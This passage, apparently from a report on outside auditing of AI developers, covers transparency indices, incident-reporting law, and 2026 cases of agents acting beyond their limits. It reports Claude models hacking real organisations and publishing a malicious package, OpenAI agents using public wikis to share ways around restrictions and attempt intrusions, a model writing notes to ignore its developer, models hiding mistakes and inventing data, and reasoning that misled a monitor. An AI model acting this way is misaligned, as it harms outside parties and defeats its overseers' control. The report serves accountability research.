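The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. It fell in 2025, but that year's figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The team also added four companies with low scores, and without them the 2025 average is about 49. Only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier, and the team had to gather the information on six companies itself.

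Individual cases are better evidence that developers are disclosing less. AI21 Labs published computing power, energy and carbon emissions figures for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

In the index, Wan and colleagues also found that flagship models generally undergo many evaluations, but that companies often leave out details an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, so readers of a system card cannot tell how far to trust a good result.

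The December 2025 edition still seems to be the standard. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about the first stage of training, was using its indicators in October. A related scorecard, *Silent Updates* (2026), covers disclosure after release. It includes a warning, which applies to all such rankings, that a low score shows missing public information, not wrongdoing by the company. A counter-auditor can use low scores to decide where to look.

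### What the law requires

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. The laws in California and the European Union are examples.

California's SB 53 makes large developers explain publicly how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

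- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

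An analysis for the California Assembly sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that companies need not tell the office about a specific and substantial danger arising from such a risk. Companies would not have to report a chatbot that discriminates against job applicants, however many people it affected.

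Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines that start when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

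| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent threat | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

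The European list is broader because it includes serious harm to people's rights, but it also has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an incident in which AI agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts did not fit cleanly into any of the categories. OpenAI had treated the incident as a research finding, and in September it promised its own reporting framework.

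The public learns little from either system. European reports go to the AI Office and national authorities. California reports include the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain these documents through records requests, and that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. Outside groups will therefore be unable to get the reports from California's regulator. The public will instead receive a yearly summary from the Office of Emergency Services. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027.

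Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the Hugging Face break-in a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois have laws that also include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined the choices California still faced in putting SB 53 into practice.

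### Failures that only the developer could find

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 are the best evidence for the developers' side. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been doing exercises that required them to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had left the connection open.

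In one incident Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. An outsider might have noticed the malware, but would have had little reason to connect it with Anthropic. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the activity. Nobody was killed or injured, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. Without Anthropic's search and its decision to publish, the public might never have heard of these attacks.

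The first account, however, was incomplete and in places too favourable to the company. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and rerun the model from points in the original transcript. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence.

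Other reassuring details changed. The July post had praised the newest of the three models for stopping once it realised that its target was real, but when researchers reran that case, the model kept attacking on most attempts. The July post had also mentioned that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows, and the September summary added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

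While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated. A search that relies on Claude to read Claude's transcripts could have a similar weakness.

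These failures also limit what anyone can learn from a system card. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier cards, but it acknowledged that its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe, so a reader could not have found the problem by comparing the cards.

Outside testers with special access can sometimes find such failures. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. A volunteer group is unlikely to get that kind of access.

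Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the company's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. It also published a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack, so anyone can check the company's reading of that case. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations, so the public depends on Anthropic's account of those incidents and on whatever METR can publish.

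## Volunteers who traced AI agents across public websites

The messages that AI agents post on public websites form a record that no developer controls, unlike the transcripts that Anthropic withheld. In September 2026 four researchers published thousands of messages that OpenAI's agents had posted on the German programmers' wiki, and volunteers soon found similar traces on other sites. This is the closest match so far to what the Independent Media Centres did, because people with no access to the company published the record before the company had publicly acknowledged it. The messages were strong evidence of what the agents had written and when, but weaker evidence of who ran them, which OpenAI's admission settled, and little evidence of why they behaved as they did.

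### How the researchers found the wiki

DSE wiki is a 25-year-old site that anyone can edit. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which appeared on 4 September, reports only 20 edits in the decade before the agents arrived. Three of its four authors worked for the nonprofit Nightingale Collective: Sydney Von Arx, who leads it, and two contractors, Cormac Slade Byrd and Spencer Kitts. The fourth, Thomas Larsen, had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. Professionals therefore made the first discovery, and volunteers got involved later.

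The team started looking for agents after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list the kinds of website where agents might be able to leave messages. The list included old wikis, and the team then checked the candidates with a script.

The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had set the agents timed tasks, usually five questions in a row, that required looking up facts on the web. OpenAI meant the agents to read web pages but not write on them. The agents used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool their results and share ways around OpenAI's restrictions. They began posting there on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week.

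The German wiki's moderator noticed the posts in early June, but apparently nobody outside OpenAI recognised them as the work of AI agents until the researchers came looking. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that the agents went undetected until late August, which is true only of the source of the posts. People who run small websites may well have similar evidence that they have mistaken for spam.

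The team published its data with its findings and invited others to write their own analyses. Within hours, Willison had converted the download into a searchable database. Readers who distrust the team can therefore go through the messages themselves, just as readers who distrusted Indymedia's editors could go through its newswire. The published copy is incomplete because the team removed personal information and anything it believed a human had written, except the moderators' deletions. The original wiki was online for comparison, but the researchers warned that it publicly logs every visitor's IP address.

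### What each clue proves

A wiki stores old versions of its pages, and the team used this history to rebuild pages that the moderator had deleted. The history shows what somebody posted and when. It is good evidence because the wiki's software recorded it automatically, long before any dispute. It has gaps because DSE wiki saved only edits longer than 64 characters, and Fractal, another wiki that the agents used, saved only those longer than 100. As a result, a few deleted pages cannot be recovered.

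Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that roughly half the agents' accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. Such names give investigators a company to ask but little more, since anyone can type a name into a wiki, and these agents sometimes posed as the site's moderators. Volunteers later found another group of agents, running on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud, that sometimes identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude, probably wrongly.

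According to ictbusiness.biz's *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5 percent of the agents' edits on the wiki came from network addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Many other companies also use Azure, so the addresses are consistent with OpenAI but don't rule out anyone else.

The wiki's visitor records offer some evidence of what OpenAI knew. Addresses linked to the company first appeared in them on 21 June, and 33 appeared on 26 June alone. An address does not identify a person or show what that person understood, but idle browsing is an unlikely explanation for so many in one day on a site that normally got two edits a year.

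The agents stopped posting on 22 June, the day after the first of those visits, having made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. They resumed only briefly, on 1 and 2 July. The researchers infer that OpenAI intervened. On this evidence alone, the moderator's deletions could have driven the agents away, or a batch of tasks could have ended on schedule. Transluce, an AI research lab, later found that similar activity on an unrelated web service collapsed on the same day, which makes the moderator an unlikely cause but is still consistent with a scheduled end.

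Together these clues made a strong circumstantial case that the agents were OpenAI's and that its staff had seen the wiki. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), published on the same day as the research, cited two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet.

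### What the published numbers count

News reports gave several totals for the agents' activity, and some misstated what the totals covered. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) attributed all 18,000 messages to DSE wiki, although the agents had also used other sites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gave roughly 17,000 for that wiki, which matches the more detailed count.

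| Figure | What it seems to cover | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | Everything the team found, on all sites | collusion.wiki |
| Nearly 17,000 edits | DSE wiki only | ictbusiness.biz |
| More than 15,000 edits | DSE wiki only, as a loose minimum | Stanciuc |
| About 13,000 edits | The week from 16 June | Willison |
| 3,700 names | Distinct names that the agents gave themselves | Ars Technica |

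None of these figures is a count of agents. The 3,700 names may stand for more or fewer agents, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. The number of edits also overstates how much information the agents exchanged, because some posts were tests and others were copies of pages that the moderator was deleting.

### The response, from 4 to 16 September

Four people told Reuters that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen an internal investigation. In the company's first response, a spokesperson denied only that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

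On Saturday 5 September OpenAI posted a longer statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed in full. In it, OpenAI described the "wiki incident" as one in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites", which confirmed that the agents were its own. It explained its silence by saying that it had considered the episode an instance of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared". It could hardly have classified the incident without knowing about it, so the statement comes close to confirming that part of Reuters' account. OpenAI did not say when it found out.

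On Monday 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it had promised in its statement, along with six reports of other concerning behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and twelve to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident but has been overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

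The six reports are the best argument for the framework because outsiders could not have written most of them. In one, models in training tried to hide their mistakes and invented missing historical data. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working notes, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI identified 27 affected notes. Other cases left public evidence, such as files that models had uploaded to hosting services without asking the user. A volunteer might have found one of those files but could not have known what it was.

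One weakness of the framework is that OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on. A repeat of the wiki incident would probably go on the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline, because the wiki belonged to somebody else. The new reports were also slow to appear. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the behaviour in the last six months, yet Fried and Sabin date two of the uploads to October and January. The company may have discovered the older cases late, but the public still waited almost a year to hear about the first of them.

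It is hard to judge how much credit the researchers deserve for the framework. The Hugging Face break-in had already put OpenAI under pressure, and Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no disclosure standard. Still, OpenAI announced the framework in a statement the day after the wiki report and published it eleven days later. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that lawmakers should expand existing laws to cover such events.

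### Kept from the public, or reported to nobody

The summary accompanying the researchers' report states that OpenAI "noticed and said nothing", but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that OpenAI said nothing in public. The European Commission had a report from OpenAI by 7 September, though outsiders don't know whether OpenAI filed it in June, in August or on the weekend after the story broke.

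If OpenAI filed its report before 4 September, the researchers revealed what the company and a regulator already knew but had not made public. If it filed afterwards, the researchers probably prompted the report, and OpenAI may also have missed the European deadline of 15 days. That deadline would have expired in early July if the incident counted as serious and staff learned of it on 21 June.

OpenAI had also passed up chances to mention the wiki. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan later said it had refused to answer. OpenAI's final account of the breach, published on 26 August, did not explicitly mention the wiki, and neither did the outside reviewers from METR, whose terms largely confined them to the week of the attack.

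A group that publishes this kind of evidence should therefore write that a developer "has not publicly disclosed" an incident. That wording is accurate whatever a regulator later reveals, so the developer cannot easily dispute it.

### Swarmchasers

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, began sharing more sites within a few hours of the wiki report. Axios reports that he had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that organises on the chat platform Discord. The group could start at once because the first team had released its evidence.

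Most of the volunteers' finds were small. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a high school teacher's wiki for chemistry students, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times.

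Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had been pulling data from a crime statistics site run by the FBI. The researchers explained that the figures were meant for the public and that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. This care helped, because a volunteer group that had announced an attack on the FBI would have had to retract the claim within a day.

Counts of the new sites also differed. Nolan counted at least 12 on 9 September. A day later Axios reported 14 for Swarmchasers and 10 that the Nightingale team had added to its own report. The lists probably overlap, so adding the totals would count some sites twice. The difference between 14 and 10 resembles the gap between Indymedia's newswire and its features column, because volunteers posted likely finds and a smaller team decided which ones to include in a report under its own name. Nobody seems to have planned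 this division of labour.

By October Swarmchasers had its own website and was publishing long investigations in English and Chinese. National public radio in the United States interviewed a member, and KASU's *Swarmchaser describes hunting down rogue AI bots* (2026) described the group as people who search the internet for AI systems that have broken free of their creators' restrictions. That description slightly overstates the evidence, since the volunteers often cannot tell who created a system or what restrictions it had.

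Website owners can sometimes trace agents better than volunteers can, because they can see every request that reaches their servers, including those that leave nothing on a page. Volunteers see only what an agent posts in public or what a site logs openly. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that the foundation discovered this and OpenAI did not report it. A group like Swarmchasers would gain a lot from persuading the owners of small sites to search their logs.

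### Transluce and the urlquery records

Transluce searched urlquery.net, a website that scans web addresses for security threats and publishes records of many of its scans. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. They released the data on 23 September.

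The team separated its evidence by how confident it was. The firmer evidence starts on 6 March, about two months before any previously reported activity, with an attempt to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. Bursts of requests for theme park statistics and Thai government data the previous November look similar but are simpler, and the team was less sure that the same agents made them. Grading finds by confidence takes little effort and would have made the early lists of affected sites much easier to use.

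The records also showed agents trying to break into three data providers in May and June: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents had ordinary research tasks unrelated to security, and turned to hacking after failing to get the data by normal means. Cable and colleagues tied the Data USA and Australian attempts to the agents from the German wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched, but did not tie the New Mexico attempt to them.

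None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded, although the researchers could not rule out success through scans that users had kept private. On the day they published, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Transluce believes the announcement overlaps with its own finding. If so, the public traces led the researchers to the right place but did not show the full extent of what had happened there.

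On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce as one of four organisations that will examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside, under protocols that cover publication. Transluce will see more than it could in September, but on terms OpenAI has agreed to, so its work there will no longer be a counter-audit.

### The Tencent report

Swarmchasers' most ambitious investigation concerned agents that had no known link to OpenAI. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), published on 14 October, describes more than 2,600 attempts by agents to extract data from Amap, a Chinese mapping service owned by Alibaba. The attempts ran from 28 September to 8 October, and most failed. The agents were trying to answer mundane questions, such as which entrance of a zoo most people choose when they navigate there.

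The report names seven contributors, two of them apparently by online handles, and lists what each one did. The volunteers looked for coordination between the agents and found none. The report therefore calls the agents a "fleet" rather than a "swarm", the word used for the earlier cases, and this restraint makes the volunteers' other findings easier to trust.

The attribution is weaker than in the German case. The agents' code ran on Tencent's cloud, but Tencent rents computing to other companies, so this alone proves no more than the Azure addresses did. The volunteers also found that the agents' restricted environment was consistent with the infrastructure behind Hunyuan, Tencent's own family of AI models, and that the agents' calendars suggested an East Asian time zone. All of this points towards Tencent's AI developers. But the case for OpenAI also looked strong before 5 September, and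 OpenAI's confirmation was what settled it. The volunteers published the questions they sent Tencent, so readers can see what the company had a chance to answer.

### Talking to agents that are still running

The volunteers released a preliminary version of the Tencent report on 4 October, while the agents were still active. Soon afterwards they found a message suggesting that agents had read it. On the web page, they then added text, invisible to human visitors, offering a service that would fetch data for agents on request. The volunteers ran the service with the help of a Claude agent and used it to ask the agents questions. As far as they know, no outsider had communicated with a running group of rogue agents before.

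In one exchange on 7 October, an agent described itself as an automated research agent checking a fact about a map. It later said it was running in a restricted Tencent environment and declined, for security reasons, to give more technical details. Its statement about the Tencent environment agreed with what the volunteers had worked out from other evidence.

Such answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because agents in the same investigation had misidentified themselves as Claude, and an agent that has read a report about itself may repeat what it read. Contact also changes what the investigators are observing. The agent in this exchange reported that the volunteers' data matched its own and that its task was complete, so the volunteers had helped it with the task they were investigating. Records from before 4 October are therefore better evidence of how the agents behaved when left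 alone than later ones.

The volunteers also deceived the agent by presenting themselves as a neutral service, and asked it about its operator's systems. They asked it to leave out passwords and other secrets, and their report includes the full list of questions, along with advice for others in the same position. A less scrupulous group might not take these precautions. Anyone who can slip questions to a live agent through a web page can also try to give it instructions, so a group that finds running agents would do better to save the evidence and alert the operator and the affected site before attempting a conversation.

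### What public traces leave out

Most AI models now write out some reasoning before they act, and OpenAI holds the written reasoning of the agents on the wiki. The Nightingale team saw only what the agents posted, and acknowledged that the reasoning would probably be much better evidence of the agents' motives and strategy. Willison wondered how the agents came to choose that wiki, and suggested that earlier rounds of training might have taught the model where to look. Transluce's records are consistent with agents learning such habits over several training runs, but Cable and colleagues write that the records do not prove it.

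This gap affects the central dispute about these incidents. Larsen told Axios that the agents had shown "egregious misaligned behavior" and had clearly acted against the developer's intentions. Many security experts replied, according to Fried and Sabin, that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI partly accepted both explanations. A log of edits can show that the agents wrote where they were not supposed to, but not whether the models understood this and went ahead anyway.

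The search method is also biased. Volunteers who look for the names and phrases of a known group of agents will mostly find more of that group. They will miss agents that give themselves no names or exchange messages where the public cannot read them. The long list of finds connected with OpenAI may mean that its agents misbehaved more than other companies' agents, or only that they used names volunteers could search for, so these lists are not a sound basis for ranking developers.

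Publishing raw logs is also risky. The Vanderbilt page had publicly exposed one user's access key, and a volunteer who copied the log as evidence would have spread the key further. The Nightingale team was plainly right to redact its data, even though the redactions made the data slightly harder to check.

OpenAI was running these agents internally, and the Nightingale researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing. Ars Technica described it as likely a test of hacking ability, while the researchers' report describes a test of looking things up. Calling the agents "deployed" stretches the word because no customer was using them, though they did act on live websites and a moderator had to clean up after them. The traces are good evidence of how a developer supervises its experiments, but much less informative about the chatbots people use every day.

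## Tests and samples taken from outside a product

To learn how a chatbot responds to its users, outsiders have to test it themselves or collect its published output. A few thousand test questions can show that a failure is common, but they will usually miss a rare one, even one that would affect thousands of people in a product with a billion users. Professional staff, not volunteers, ran the best-known recent studies, although a single researcher produced one of the most detailed accounts of the sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot Grok.

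### Four designs

The simplest design repeats the same prompt. The tester writes down the question and the marking rule in advance, then opens a new session for each attempt so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The tester saves every reply and counts the failures. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A tester who asked each question only once might easily have missed the inconsistencies that daily repetition revealed.

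Testers look for discrimination by writing pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, such as the name on a job application. They send both versions on the same days, because an update halfway through could otherwise look like bias. Whoever marks the answers should not know which version produced them. If the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the trait is the likely cause, since the prompts were otherwise identical and tested under the same conditions.

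Test accounts are useful when a product adapts to the person using it. The tester registers as a 13-year-old, for example, follows a script and records what happens. An otherwise identical adult account should follow the same script. Without that comparison, the test can show that the product gave bad advice to a user registered as a child, but not whether the registered age affected the advice.

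When a system posts its output publicly, researchers can draw a random sample without prompting the system. They classify each item and multiply the share of harmful items by the total number published. Only this one of the four designs can estimate how much harm a product actually produced. It requires both a sample in which every item had an equal chance of selection and a reliable total.

### How many trials a test needs

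If a chatbot fails on a proportion *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 0.05 after about 3/*p* attempts, which gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Failures if a billion users each ask once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 50 million |
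| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1,000 |

By the same rule, finding no failures is a weak result for a small group. A group that runs 3,000 tests and sees none can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. If a billion users each asked one such question, a rate just below that would still mean nearly a million failures.

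Testers can do much better if they have some idea where to look. A failure that affects one conversation in a million overall might affect one in a hundred of those that mention a particular medicine, and testers would probably find it with 300 well-chosen prompts. But they would know the failure rate only for conversations that mention the medicine, and would still need to find out how common those are.

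Comparing two groups takes more work. Imagine that a chatbot gives bad career advice to 5 percent of people with one kind of name and 8 percent with another. Researchers commonly want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (called 80 percent power) and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of trials needed in each group is then roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

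where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. With rates of 0.05 and 0.08 the answer is about 1,060 per group, or 2,120 in all. On average those trials would produce 53 failures in one group and 85 in the other, a gap just large enough to stand out from ordinary luck. A volunteer who ran 100 trials per group would miss the difference about six times out of seven. Telling 5 percent from 6 percent would take around 8,200 trials per group.

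These calculations assume that each trial is a separate random draw from the questions the tester cares about. Repeating one question a thousand times shows very precisely how the chatbot responds to that question, but almost nothing about how it responds to others. A group that compares twenty different traits should also expect about one false alarm, even if the chatbot treats everyone the same.

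### The broadcasters' test of news answers

The largest of the recent outside studies covered news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries. They chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and put each one in a new chat to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Without knowing which assistant had written which answer, 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster.

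They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three assistants.

Gemini had the fewest significant problems of the four on factual accuracy alone, in about 14 percent of answers against 20 percent for ChatGPT, according to the report's appendix. Its high total came mostly from missing, wrong or uncheckable sources. That is a fault in a news product, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would probably conclude that Gemini got its facts wrong three times out of four.

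The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48 percent of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have made the headline figure much higher or lower, and adding more countries would not have fixed this.

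Reuters asked the companies for comment on the findings, but its story, published in Deccan Herald as *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows*, reported only their earlier statements. Google had welcomed feedback, OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to address invented answers, and Perplexity had advertised 93.9 percent factual accuracy for one of its research modes.

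The project's structure partly resembled Indymedia's, since local organisations applied a shared method in their own languages and each was responsible for the quality of its own data. However, it was not community-run. Salaried journalists marked the answers, and their employers had an interest in the result, because the same report includes a call for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work. That interest makes it more important to publish the answers and marks together.

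Another weakness was speed. By the time the study appeared in October, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Why later news tests disagree

Other groups have since tested chatbots' answers about the news, and their results look contradictory because they counted different things. For two weeks in February 2026, Stanford University researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions a day from BBC stories and put them to six chatbots, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026). In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a test by Forum AI on politics, health care and foreign affairs.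 The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which tracks false claims in the news, then built questions from Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that the chatbots mostly debunked it and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

| Test | Questions | What the testers counted | Result |
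|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, mid-2025 | 30, in 14 languages | A significant problem of any of five kinds | 45% of answers |
| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | 2,100 multiple-choice | A wrong choice | 12% of answers |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | More than 3,100 | A factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% of those answers |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 | Whether the answer challenged a falsehood | Mostly yes |

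Chatbots probably improved between the first test and the last, but the table cannot show by how much, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than writing a paragraph with correct sources. When the Stanford team made the chatbots answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. In the same study, the chatbots answered about 79 percent of the Hindi service's questions correctly but at least 89 percent in each of the other five services, a gap that a single average would have hidden. They did worse in Hindi mainly because they failed to find the Hindi article and relied on an English source on the same broad subject. Volunteers who speak a language left out of the big studies could find similar gaps with a few hundred questions.

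### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok published the results as replies, so outsiders could count them.

Bouchaud (2026) produced *Grok Unleashed* alone for AI Forensics, a French non-profit funded by foundations. The report covers 20,000 images, collected without filtering for content, that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. A Google AI model classified 53 percent of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. About 2 percent of all the images showed somebody who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed those images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire.

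The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit with paid staff, took a random sample of the same size from 29 December to 8 January. The New York Times (2026) reported that about 65 percent of the sampled images were sexualised and that 101 showed sexualised children. CCDH estimated from the sample that there were more than three million sexualised images in total, including over 23,000 of children.

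Anyone can calculate the sampling error in those totals. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and put Grok's total output at 4.6 million. The 65 percent share is accurate to within about 0.7 points, which puts the total number of sexualised images between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

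Classification errors are a bigger concern than sampling error. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that CCDH used an OpenAI model that scored 95 percent on a measure combining false alarms and misses, and that people checked all the images of children. If 5 percent of the images labelled sexualised were false alarms, and the model missed no sexualised images, the true total would be about 150,000 lower than the estimate. That difference is five times the sampling margin, but it would hardly change the conclusion.

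The New York Times made its own count by running two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January and checking a selection by hand. The Decoder reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH's estimate of three million covers men, women and children over eleven days, so the two estimates are closer per day, at about 200,000 and 273,000, than in total.

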